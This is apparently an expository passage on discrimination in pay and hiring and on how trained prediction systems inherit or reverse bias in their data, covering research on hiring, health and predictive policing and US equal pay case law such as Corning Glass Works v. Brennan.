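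To connect the two rounds, Bohren and colleagues estimated how many local jobs an applicant could apply for and surveyed hiring managers about how often a callback leads to a job. On these estimates, about half of the total discrimination in the second round came from discrimination in the first.

In another of their experiments, hiring managers assessed résumés with recommendation letters written by a language model. They estimated wages 21% higher for applicants with men's names and letters written for men than for applicants with women's names and letters written for women. When the women's applications came with the men's letters, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The managers responded to the biased descriptions but showed little bias against women's names themselves, so hiding the names would not have helped much.

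### What "controlling for occupation" hides

Researchers can't assign real careers at random, so to study pay they usually use a wage decomposition. This splits the average gap into a part that goes with measured differences between the groups, such as experience, and a part that doesn't. One version is

gap = (men's experience − women's experience) × men's pay per year of experience + women's experience × (men's pay per year − women's pay per year)

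Suppose everyone starts at £7 an hour. Men average ten years' experience and earn an extra 50p an hour for each year, while women average eight years and earn an extra 40p. Men then earn £12 on average and women £10.20, a gap of £1.80. Valued at the men's rate, women's two fewer years of experience explain £1 of the gap, and the lower rate for their eight years leaves 80p unexplained. Valued at the women's rate, the two years explain only 80p and leave £1 unexplained. Even in this simple case, the split depends on which rate is used.

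Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn applied the method to US data in *The Gender Wage Gap* (2017). In 2010, women working full time earned about 79% as much per hour as men. Adjusting for education, experience and similar characteristics raised this only to about 82%. When they also adjusted for occupation, industry and union coverage, the figure rose to about 92%. The unexplained gap is about 18% or 8%, depending largely on whether occupation is a legitimate explanation.

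Controlling for occupation can hide pay gaps caused by discrimination. Suppose a retailer employs 100 men and 100 women. Eighty of the women work in shops for £11 and 20 in the warehouse for £12, while 20 of the men work in shops and 80 in the warehouse at the same rates. Women average £11.20 and men £11.80. Men and women earn the same within each job, so controlling for occupation reduces the 60p gap to zero. But if the warehouse manager turns women away, discrimination caused the whole gap, and the adjustment has removed all of it. Economists call occupation a "bad control" in such cases because discrimination affects which jobs people hold.

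Leaving occupation out can be misleading too. If the women prefer shop work because of its hours, some of the 60p may be pay they were willing to give up. Even the 8% that remains after every adjustment doesn't isolate discrimination, because it includes the effects of anything else that influences pay and that the researchers didn't measure. The true figure could be higher or lower, and finding out which requires knowing how people came to be in their jobs.

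Differences in occupation don't explain the whole pay gap between women and men. *The Numbers Don’t Add Up* (2026), from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, reports that women earned at least 5% less than men in more than four-fifths of US occupations in 2025. These comparisons don't adjust for experience, and people with the same job title may do different work.

Bailey, Helgerman and Stuart studied how US anti-discrimination laws of the 1960s affected wages. They expected federal law to matter most in the 28 states without their own equal pay laws, and women's wages there rose 4% more than men's. This shows that the market wage for women depended partly on what employers were legally allowed to pay. It doesn't prove that women had been underpaid by 4%, because a law can push pay above what work is worth to an employer.

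### When women enter an occupation

The retailer's wage gap might exist because people undervalue work that women do. Some evidence comes from US occupations between 1950 and 2000, when pay tended to fall as the share of women in them rose, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Factsheet*.

Levanon, England and Allison (2009), in *Occupational Feminization and Pay*, tested two explanations for why mostly female occupations pay less. According to the devaluation theory, employers pay less for work because women do it. According to the queuing theory, the low pay comes first. Employers prefer men, men take the best-paid jobs, and women get the jobs that men don't want. Both theories predict the same pay gap, so wages from a single point in time can't show which is right.

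The order of events can help distinguish devaluation from queuing. If devaluation is right, pay should fall after the share of women rises, whereas under queuing, low pay should come first. Levanon and colleagues followed occupations through the US censuses of 1950 to 2000 with fixed-effects models, which compare each occupation with itself at other times. This removes the influence of stable differences between occupations, such as surgery requiring more training than cleaning. They found substantial evidence for devaluation and little for queuing.

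Fixed effects don't control for things that change over time. If new machinery makes a job easier, the job may attract more women and also pay less, without either change causing the other. Women's entry could also lower pay by crowding the occupation.

Hadas Mandel extended the study of these trends to 2015 in *A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction*. The raw link between an occupation's share of women and lower pay weakened after 1960 and was insignificant by 2015. Once Mandel controlled for education, however, the pay penalty for occupations with more women grew over time. Women had been moving into occupations that require a lot of education, which usually pay well, and this masked the penalty. Controlling for education revealed a gap here, while controlling for occupation hid one in the retailer example, so whether to include a control depends on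 what caused the differences it adjusts for.

Of these explanations, devaluation is the strongest reason not to copy the retailer's wages, because a pay system that copied the £11 would keep the discount. If queuing explains the wage instead, £11 may be fair pay for an unattractive job, and the unfairness lies in who has to take it.

### Deleting the last salary

An employer with no prejudice can still pass on someone else's by asking applicants what they used to earn. If the retailer offers all recruits 5% more than their last wage, a man who earned £12 gets £12.60 and an equally able woman who earned £11 gets £11.55. The gap between them grows from £1 to £1.05. In Marketplace's *How salary history bans can raise wages for female and Black workers* (2020), the economist James Bessen described such an employer's position as "I may not be at all discriminatory" but "I'm perpetuating discrimination."

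Tunc (2025) points out that past pay may also indicate how productive a worker is or what other offers they could get. Over the past decade, a number of US states and cities have banned employers from asking about it, so researchers can see what happens when decision-makers lose a record that is informative but may reflect past unfairness.

Most studies of the bans use a difference-in-differences design. They measure how much pay changed in places with a ban and subtract the change over the same period in places without one. This removes national trends and permanent differences between places, but it assumes that pay in both groups would have moved in parallel without the bans.

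Bessen, Denk and Meng (2021) found in *Perpetuating Wage Inequality* that the bans raised the pay of people who changed jobs, by 6.4% for women and 7.6% for non-white workers. Their early estimates, which Marketplace reported the year before, were 8% to 9% for women and 13% to 16% for Black workers, so the exact sizes should be treated with some caution. Employers also began stating wages in job ads more often.

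Studies of the whole workforce find smaller effects, as one would expect, because most people don't change jobs in a given year. If one worker in six changes jobs and gains 6%, the average gain is only 1%. Hansen and McNichols, in *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap*, found that the first statewide bans raised women's earnings relative to men's by 1%. They confirmed this with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble the state with the ban. Sinha, in *US Salary History Bans* (2022), compared states that banned the question for all employers with states that had no ban, and found that the gender gap in hourly wages shrank by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. Almost all the change came from higher pay for women rather than lower pay for men.

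Researchers disagree about whether the bans work. Jesse Davis, a finance professor, told the Kenan Institute, a business research center at the University of North Carolina, that his team found employers made more cautious offers when they lacked salary information. New hires' wages fell, and the gender gap hardly changed. In the published version of their study, Meng, Bessen and Denk found no sign of such adverse reactions in the short run. The two teams may have studied different kinds of workers and employers, and it is not clear which result is more typical.

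If the positive findings are right, the bans removed perhaps a tenth of the overall gender pay gap in their first few years. The effect could grow as more people change jobs. Still, most of the gap must come from sources other than past pay, so deleting past pay from a dataset would leave most of it in place.

### Hiding the criminal record

Another deletion had a much worse result. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record.

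For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They varied the applicants' race and whether they had a record. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change. The gap then rose to 43% in the published paper, though the Princeton Alumni Weekly reported 45% from the working paper.

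Agan and Starr's explanation is statistical discrimination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants have a criminal record, and that an employer will interview only people whose chance of having one is below 20%. If the application form asks about records, the employer interviews everyone without one. If the law removes the question, the employer judges by race and interviews all the white applicants and none of the Black ones. For every 100 applicants of each race, ten white applicants with records gain an interview and seventy Black applicants without records lose one.

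Evidence on employment is mixed. The Washington Examiner describes a study by Jennifer Doleac in which Black and Hispanic men without college degrees were significantly less likely to have a job after ban-the-box laws. But Shoag and Veuger concluded that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women. Both findings could be partly true, since the laws may help people with records while harming people whom employers wrongly suspect of having one. Agan and Starr argue in a research brief that banning the box alone is a counterproductive way to reduce racial disparity in employment. They suggest combining it with stronger enforcement against discrimination, or with incentives to hire people with records.

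Salary-history bans and ban-the-box laws both removed an input associated with group membership, but employers had used these inputs differently. A low past wage could count against a woman because an earlier employer had underpaid her, while a clean criminal record protected a Black applicant from an assumption about his group. In Phelps's formula, hiding the record is like making the test useless, so the employer has only the group average to go on.

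The effect of deleting an input also depends on what people use in its place. After the salary bans, some employers advertised a wage, which is the same for every applicant. After ban-the-box laws, employers seem to have relied more on race. The salary bans could have backfired similarly if employers had guessed each woman's past pay from the average for women. A woman who had already earned £12 would then have been better off if the employer had been allowed to ask about her pay.

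If past salaries or criminal records are deleted from a learning system's data, the system may still be able to estimate them from names, addresses or gaps in employment. To find out whether the deletion has helped, the designer has to compare the decisions each group receives with and without the deleted data.

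## When does a trained system inherit the bias in its data?

A system's designer chooses what information it receives about each person and also its label, the quantity it learns to predict. A retailer that wants help with hiring could have a system predict whom its managers would hire or how well each applicant would do the job. The data for both labels come from the same managers, but their prejudice may not get into the system in both cases. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows why the popular slogan "bias in, bias out" holds for systems that predict decisions but can fail for systems that predict results.

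### Prejudiced officers and missing results

The paper's main example is police officers who stop pedestrians and decide whether to search them for contraband. Y is 1 if a person is carrying contraband and 0 if not. R is 1 for members of the group the officers are prejudiced against (Black pedestrians in this example) and 0 for everyone else. X is whatever else the police record about the stop, such as the person's age and the time and place. U is what the officer notices but does not record, such as how nervous the person seems.

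An officer gains 1 from finding contraband, pays a cost c for each search, and gets an extra payoff τ from searching someone in the disfavored group, which makes this a model of taste-based discrimination. The officer therefore searches when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left side is the probability that the person is carrying contraband, given everything the officer knows. For most people it has to reach c before the officer searches them, but for the disfavored group it only has to reach c − τ.

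Officers learn whether someone had contraband only by searching them, so the data contain no result for anyone they didn't search. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Banks and employers have the same problem, because banks see repayment only from people they lend to and employers see the work only of people they hire. Doctors can confirm a diagnosis only in patients they test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies the problem in systems that use recordings of the heart's electrical activity to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. Doctors decide whom to test partly on clinical information that the recordings lack, and this information corresponds to U.

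### One set of searches, three labels

Rambachan and Roth proved three theorems about how an ideal learner's predictions change as the officers' prejudice, τ, increases. Each theorem is about predictions for members of the disfavored group with given recorded characteristics X.

- If the system predicts Y and learns only from people the officers searched, its predicted risk for the disfavored group falls or stays the same. This is bias reversal.
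- If the system predicts whether officers would search someone, and learns from everyone, its prediction for the disfavored group rises or stays the same. This is bias inheritance.
- If the system learns from everyone but counts people the officers did not search as innocent, its prediction for the disfavored group also rises or stays the same, so this is bias inheritance too.

Suppose that half of each group has a 10% risk of carrying contraband and the other half has a 50% risk. Officers can tell the halves apart by behavior that they don't record. If c is 0.3, unprejudiced officers search only the high-risk half of each group. If τ is 0.2, the threshold for the disfavored group drops to 0.1, so officers search everyone in that group. If each group has 100 people, officers find contraband on 30 of the 100 people they search in the disfavored group and on 25 of the 50 they search in the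 other.

| What the system predicts | Disfavored group | Other group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 30% | 50% | Reversal |
| A search | 100% | 50% | Inheritance |
| Contraband, counting unsearched people as innocent | 30% | 25% | Inheritance |

If the officers had been unprejudiced, the predictions would have been the same for both groups: 50% in the top and middle rows, and 25% in the bottom row.

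In the top row, prejudice affects only who gets into the data. When officers search only people who behave suspiciously, the sample is riskier than the group as a whole, so the system overestimates the group's risk. Officers prejudiced against a group search more of its members, which makes the sample more typical and lowers the prediction. Here they search everyone in the disfavored group, so the system predicts that group's risk correctly. It still overestimates the risk of the other group, although the true average is 30% for both.

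In the other two rows, everyone is in the data, and prejudice changes the labels instead. The bottom row is easy to misjudge because the search results are genuine, but the analyst also records every unsearched person as innocent, which makes the group that officers search more look guiltier. Rambachan and Roth note that this is common in some medical applications, where an untested patient counts as healthy.

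The middle row matters most for value learning, because a system that predicts searches imitates choices. Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from choices, and a learner that correctly inferred these officers' reward function would find τ in it.

Imitation can even make the disparity worse. The officers searched half of the other group, but if the department used the imitating system to search everyone with a score of at least 60%, it would search the whole disfavored group and nobody else, because a cutoff turns a difference in probabilities into an all-or-nothing rule.

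### The limits of reversal

Prejudice produces more labels for the disfavored group in policing and fewer in hiring, but Rambachan and Roth show that the bias can reverse in both settings. In hiring, a prejudiced manager sets a higher bar for the disfavored group, so the few members who are hired are unusually good.

Suppose the retailer's warehouse gets equal numbers of male and female applicants. In each group, a third have a 40% chance of doing the job well, a third have a 60% chance and a third have an 80% chance. The manager can tell at interview which third an applicant belongs to but doesn't record it. He hires men with at least a 50% chance and women with at least a 70% chance. The men he hires do well 70% of the time and the women 80%. A system trained on their performance will therefore favor female applicants, although male and female applicants both average 60%. A system trained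 to predict his hiring decisions will give men a score of two thirds and women a score of one third.

The system that predicts performance overestimates women by 20 percentage points and men by 10, so it is more lenient toward women but less accurate about them. Conversely, if the manager had held women to a lower standard to help them, the women he hired would have done worse on average, and the system would have learned to rate women lower.

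Reversal requires selective labels, a decision-maker who holds the disfavored group to a different threshold, and useful information missing from the data. If the manager had recorded his interview impressions, the system could have compared men and women who made the same impression and would have found no difference between them. Rambachan and Roth also assume that nobody distorts the measured outcome, for instance by planting evidence. They show that reversal still occurs with some random error in officers' judgments, but other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping, may have different effects.

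Reversal also does not mean that the system is fair. The theorem compares systems trained on more and less prejudiced decisions, but it does not establish whether either treats the group as it should. Rambachan and Roth argue that if a system trained on prejudiced searches is unfair to Black people, one trained on unprejudiced searches would be even more unfair to them.

Removing race from the data makes no difference if the remaining information reveals it. If the remaining information reveals race only partly, the result can favor either group. Suppose that most Black people live in one district and most white people in another, and that prejudiced officers carry out their additional searches mostly on Black people in the white district. The lower predictions will then apply to everyone in the white district, and most of the people who benefit will be white.

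Rambachan and Roth tested their results on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk program, under which police made over four million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the missing information U. They then simulated different levels of prejudice by deleting the results of half the searches, choosing the deletions so that Black people's share of the remaining searches ranged from 80% to 95%. As the simulated prejudice increased, a system trained to predict contraband among people searched put fewer Black people in the riskier half of the population, while systems trained on the other two labels put more there. The test shows that the effects can appear in realistic data, but the prejudice was simulated and took exactly the form that the theory assumes.

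### Systems that copy decisions

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes an early case of inherited bias at a British medical school in the 1980s. The school had far more applicants than places, so it developed a program to sort them and trained it on its own past admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the staff who made those decisions apparently had. A British medical journal commented that the program was not adding bias but "merely reflecting that already in the system".

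In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much bias a more modern system picks up. They used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. Treating those scores as the truth, they added b points on average to each man's score and subtracted b points on average from each woman's. They then trained models to predict the altered scores from text embeddings, lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a document's content.

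The models did not receive the applicants' gender, but the embeddings gave it away. Given a random man and a random woman, a simple model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. To measure bias, the researchers used a language model to write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. On average, the predicted score for the male version exceeded that for the female version by

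gap = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The altered scores favored men by an additional 2b points. The 0.912 measures how much more male the embeddings look when the cues change, so the models inherited about 91% of the added bias. When b was 2.5, the gap was about 3.9 points, and a program admitting the top 20% by predicted score would have admitted almost no women.

The −0.67 means that models trained on the original scores slightly favored women. Islev and colleagues don't think the admissions officers did, because models with more information about applicants showed virtually no bias. They think instead that the embeddings miss some qualities that are more common among women, so the models use gender as a proxy for them. Missing information about applicants could also explain why Amazon's experimental hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", though most people assume this well-known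 failure came from prejudiced hiring decisions in the training data.

Their remedy keeps the biased labels but changes the inputs. A language model scores each application on hundreds of criteria chosen by experts, such as grades in relevant courses, and the system predicts from those scores alone. This reduced the disparities between groups and improved the quality of the applicants selected. It works because the criteria reveal less about gender, which lowers the 0.912 figure. In this experiment, however, the added bias depended only on gender. If real admissions officers undervalued something that women do more often, such as unpaid care work, a system that scored applicants on it could still learn to undervalue it.

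### When the outcome is biased too

A system that predicts results instead of decisions can still be unfair if the results are measured unfairly. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American hospitals and insurers were using commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The tool in the study was supposed to predict how much care patients would need, but its label was the cost of their care.

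The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra help. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Diagnoses depend partly on access to doctors, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

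The software did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients' cost $4,995. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons such as difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a system that predicted spending accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

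To estimate how the bias affected who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new systems that differed only in their labels, and looked at the 3% of patients each ranked highest.

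| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, while the selected patients' share of total costs fell by about four percentage points. Human oversight made much less difference. Doctors could enroll patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% if enrollment had depended on the scores alone.

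The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained the same type of model, on the same input data, to predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

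This case did not involve selective labels, because the hospital knew every patient's costs. In hiring and education, both problems often occur together. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a university that sees grades only for the students it admits, when discrimination may also have affected those grades. The two biases can then have opposite effects. In the warehouse example, the women who got jobs did well 80% of the time and the men 70%. If supervisors' ratings understated women's success rate by 15 points, their recorded rate would be 65%, and a system trained on the ratings would favor men.

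Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that such choices are easier to examine in a system than in a person. A manager may not know why he preferred one applicant, but a developer has to specify exactly what a system predicts, so a court can ask whether that choice was reasonable. They add that this will help only if the law makes developers keep their training data and records.

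A system may need to know applicants' race to correct a biased record. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than for equally able white students. A system given applicants' race could learn that Black students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions. Without that information, it would have to treat everyone's letters the same way. The correction works only if grades are a fairer measure than the letters.

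### Hiring systems that explore

An employer can't learn much about people it has rarely hired, even if it measures performance fairly. Li, Raymond and Bergman studied this problem in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

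The researchers built two systems to choose whom to interview. The standard system estimated each applicant's chance of getting and accepting a job if interviewed, and picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring system added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

If two applicants each have an estimated chance of 20%, but the uncertainty is two percentage points for the first and ten for the second, their scores are about 24% and 40%. The exploring system interviews the second applicant because it will learn more from the result. Uncertainty depends on everything in the application, including education and work history, and is greatest for people who differ most from those in the training data.

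| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard system | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring system | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

Both systems seem to have been much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but the standard system more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the exploring system more than doubled it. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring system's data, the share was 14%, still higher than under the recruiters.

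The hiring rates for the two systems are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done (the problem of selective labels). Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from similar applicants who did get interviews. This would be misleading if recruiters had screened out weak applicants using information that the data lacked. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. If recruiters had such information, the applicants picked by the strictest ones should have done best in interviews, but they did no better than those picked by lenient recruiters.

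The standard system predicted results and still reduced the Black and Hispanic share. This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth's theorem that prejudice can make such a system more lenient, because the theorem compares systems trained on different data, not a system with the recruiters it might replace. Reversal also depends on decision-makers having useful unrecorded information, and these recruiters apparently had little. The result that the system predicted was itself a decision by the company's managers, who may have been prejudiced too.

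The standard system did not copy the recruiters, but Li and colleagues built a separate model that did. Among applicants who got interviews, those this model ranked highly were no more likely to get a job than the rest. They report that commercial developers often train hiring systems to predict recruiters' decisions, or count everyone who didn't get an interview as a failure. In Rambachan and Roth's analysis, these two choices of label are the ones that inherit bias.

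Li and colleagues ran their systems on past applications, so they could update the systems only with the results of applicants the recruiters had also chosen. They had performance ratings for 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, too few to show reliably whether the systems would find better workers. The higher share of Black and Hispanic applicants might not last, because the bonuses for unfamiliar applicants shrink as the system learns. If those applicants turned out to be weaker, the system would stop choosing them.

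### How a record can reinforce itself

If an employer keeps retraining a system on the results of the system's own choices, an early mistake can become permanent. The system rejects a group, gets no new evidence about it and goes on rejecting it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this kind of feedback in software that uses past crime records to recommend where police should patrol. An earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac had suggested that PredPol, a system then in use in Los Angeles, would keep sending police to the same parts of Oakland regardless of where drug crime occurred.

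Ensign and colleagues explained the result with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer patrols two areas, A and B.

1. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each crime on record in B.
2. Each morning, someone draws a ball at random, and its color decides which area the officer visits. The ball goes back in the urn.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes in.
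4. The next day's draw uses the updated urn.

Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any visit to either area. The areas have equal crime rates, so each should get half the patrols. But if the urn starts with one ball of each color, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on early luck. If it starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones because police used to concentrate on A, A's share will settle around 75%. Further patrols won't correct the starting record, because the officer finds more crime in A simply by going there more often.

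A small real difference in crime has a more extreme effect. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, an officer patrolling in proportion to crime would go to B about 52% of the time. With 50 balls of each color at the start, the first ball added has a 52% chance of being black. Each black ball makes the next visit to B slightly more likely, which makes the next black ball more likely. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

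But "eventually" can be a very long time. With rates this close and 50 balls of each color at the start, it would typically take roughly 12 million recorded crimes across the two areas for B to receive even three quarters of the patrols. When crime rates differ only slightly, the more practical worry is therefore that the influence of the starting record persists.

The process is faster when the difference is larger and when old records expire, as they did in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimates of actual drug use, one area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation ended up sending it 100%.

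Residents can also report crimes when no officer is nearby, which weakens the feedback but doesn't eliminate it. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, the model's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols. That is much closer to 56.7%, but it assumes that residents everywhere are equally likely to report a crime, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

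"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" suggests correcting the feedback by discarding some of the officers' discoveries. Suppose an officer goes to area A on 900 days and area B on 100, and finds a crime on 10% of days in each. The record will show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the police discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, they keep nine from each, and the areas correctly look the same. In simulations of the urn model and a version of PredPol, this correction brought patrols close to the right proportions. The correction would not help if officers recorded offenses in one area that they ignored in the other, because the records would be wrong even after adjusting for the number of patrols.

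An employer could make a similar adjustment by giving more weight to the results of people whom its system seldom chooses. But if the system never chooses them, there are no results to weight. Rateike and colleagues therefore consider systems that give everyone at least a small chance of selection. This is easier to defend when selection means an interview than when it means a police search. Small chances also make learning erratic, because each person selected with a 1% chance has to count as 100 people, and a single unusual result can change the system's decisions. Rateike and colleagues reduced this instability by also learning from the applications of people the system had rejected, which are available even though those people's results are not.

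## Can past pay or the market justify unequal pay in the United States?

An employer whose wages reproduce an old gap between men and women can often truthfully say that it pays the market rate, or that it offers recruits a little more than they earned before. Using the first explanation as a legal excuse is called a market-rate defense. American judges have had to decide which explanations excuse a gap, and they have developed competing rules for telling a legitimate wage from one that reflects past injustice.

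### Equal work and four exceptions

The Equal Pay Act of 1963 forbids employers to pay one sex less than the other for equal work in the same establishment. Work is equal if it requires equal skill, effort and responsibility under similar working conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974) that the Secretary of Labor, or a worker who sues, first has to prove that the employer pays one sex less for equal work. The employer then has to prove that the difference comes from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of production, or "any other factor other than sex". Employers who cite the market or past pay rely on this last exception. An employer that loses has to raise the lower wage and may not cut the higher one.

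Congress took its definition of equal work from industry. The original bill mentioned only skill. Business witnesses objected that their job evaluation plans also gave points for effort, responsibility and working conditions, so Congress added all three. One of these witnesses represented Corning Glass Works, and the testimony later helped defeat the company in court.

### The night inspectors

Before 1925, Corning ran its plants in New York and Pennsylvania only by day, and women did all the inspection work. New machinery then made a night shift worthwhile, but both states barred women from working at night, so Corning recruited men from its day shift. Most came from the blowing room, where the lowest wage was 48 cents an hour. Women inspectors earned 20 to 30 cents. Corning paid the men 53 cents after they demanded more than the women's wage, partly because they already earned more and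 partly, according to some evidence, because they thought inspection was demeaning "women's work".

The gap outlasted the conditions that produced it. In 1944 a union agreement introduced a supplement for everyone who worked nights, but Corning paid it on top of the male inspectors' higher base wage. The gap remained when the Equal Pay Act took effect, although both states had relaxed their bans on night work by then.

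Corning first argued that day and night work do not have similar working conditions. The Court agreed that a layman might see them as different, but Congress had borrowed the term "working conditions" from job evaluation, where it covers physical hazards and surroundings such as fumes. Corning's own representative had told Congress this, and the company's evaluation plans had consistently given the day and night jobs equal scores.

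That left the fourth exception. The Court accepted that employers may pay extra for night work because it is less attractive, but Corning had to prove that the higher base wage paid for night work. When the gap began, men in other jobs earned the same at night as during the day. If the extra 23 to 33 cents had been for night work, those men would have received a similar amount.

The Court ruled against Corning by five votes to three. It found that the gap arose because men would not work at the women's rates, in a job market where Corning could pay women less for the same work. The Court called this "understandable as a matter of economics", but illegal once Congress had required equal pay. Corning probably did have to pay about 53 cents to get men out of the blowing room. The Court still treated the men's wage as the fair price of inspection and the women's as depressed, because the law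 did not allow pay to depend on the inspector's sex.

Corning said it had corrected the problem in 1966, when it opened the night jobs to women. Women took 152 of the next 278 vacancies. But the day inspectors, nearly all of them women, still earned the lower base wage. Comparing women's and men's pay on the night shift would have missed this disparity. Corning had apparently paid women the same night rate as men when they temporarily worked nights during the Second World War, without correcting the wage for day work.

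In 1969 Corning gave all new inspectors the same base wage but let existing staff keep a higher rate when they worked nights. The new rule depended on hiring date and shift and did not mention sex. The Court rejected it too, because the day inspectors would have qualified for the higher rate if Corning had paid them equally from the start.

### When the jobs differ

The Equal Pay Act does not help the retailer's shop staff, because shop work and warehouse work are different jobs even if an assessor scores them the same. In 1963, Congress considered banning lower pay for comparable work but decided against it. Such workers have therefore turned to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination more generally. Their argument that employers should pay the same for work of equal value is called comparable worth in the United States.

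*County of Washington v. Gunther* (1981) gave some hope to women challenging low pay for work that was not equal to men's. As the Seventh Circuit recounted in *American Nurses' Ass'n v. State of Ill* (1986), a county paid women who guarded female prisoners less than men who guarded male prisoners. The work was not equal, because the male prisoners were more dangerous and each man guarded about ten times as many prisoners. But the women alleged that the county's own study had put their proper pay at 95% of the men's, and that the county disregarded the study and paid them much less. The Supreme Court held that Title VII could cover such a claim, but stressed that it was not ruling on comparable worth.

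Washington State law required salaries to reflect market rates, so officials surveyed about 2,700 employers every two years. According to the Washington Secretary of State, Governor Evans wrote that if salaries were biased, "then we must move to reverse this inequity". In 1974 the state hired a consultant, Norman Willis, to compare 62 job categories that were at least 70% female with 59 that were at least 70% male. Willis scored each job out of 600 points: up to 280 for knowledge and skills, 160 for accountability, 140 for mental demands and 20 for working conditions. Jobs held mostly by women paid about 20% less than jobs of comparable worth held mostly by men.

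The state repeated the study in 1976 and 1980 but didn't legislate until 1983, when it adopted a comparable-worth plan to take effect over ten years. By then two unions had sued on behalf of about 15,500 employees, asking for equal pay immediately. The trial judge ruled for them. *The Lessons of AFSCME v. State of Washington*, written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the judge found "overwhelming" evidence of discrimination.

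The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees v. State of Washington* (1985). (The circuits are federal appeals courts, most of which cover a group of states.) The unions could argue discrimination under Title VII in two ways, and the court rejected both.

One was disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. An employer can be liable for a neutral practice, such as the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, that disproportionately harms one group without a business need. The court held that market-based pay is not a single practice of this kind, because it results from surveys, hearings, budgets and legislation as well as supply and demand. But a wage can have many causes and still be unfair. If anything, each additional decision behind a wage is another point where discrimination can affect it, and makes the wage harder to challenge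 as disparate impact.

The other route, disparate treatment, requires proof that the employer chose a policy at least partly because of its effect on women. Knowing about the effect is not enough. The unions pointed to the Willis study and to state ads from 1960 to 1973 that restricted jobs to one sex. The court found this insufficient because the state "did not create the market disparity" and nobody had shown that the state set salaries with a sexist motive.

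On this view, an employer may legitimately pay a market wage that it merely accepts, even if other people's discrimination produced that wage. This is a defensible rule for assigning blame, but it does little to show whether the wage is fair. In Bergmann's crowding model, the employers who pay £11.50 have done nothing wrong, but the wage is low because other employers shut women out.

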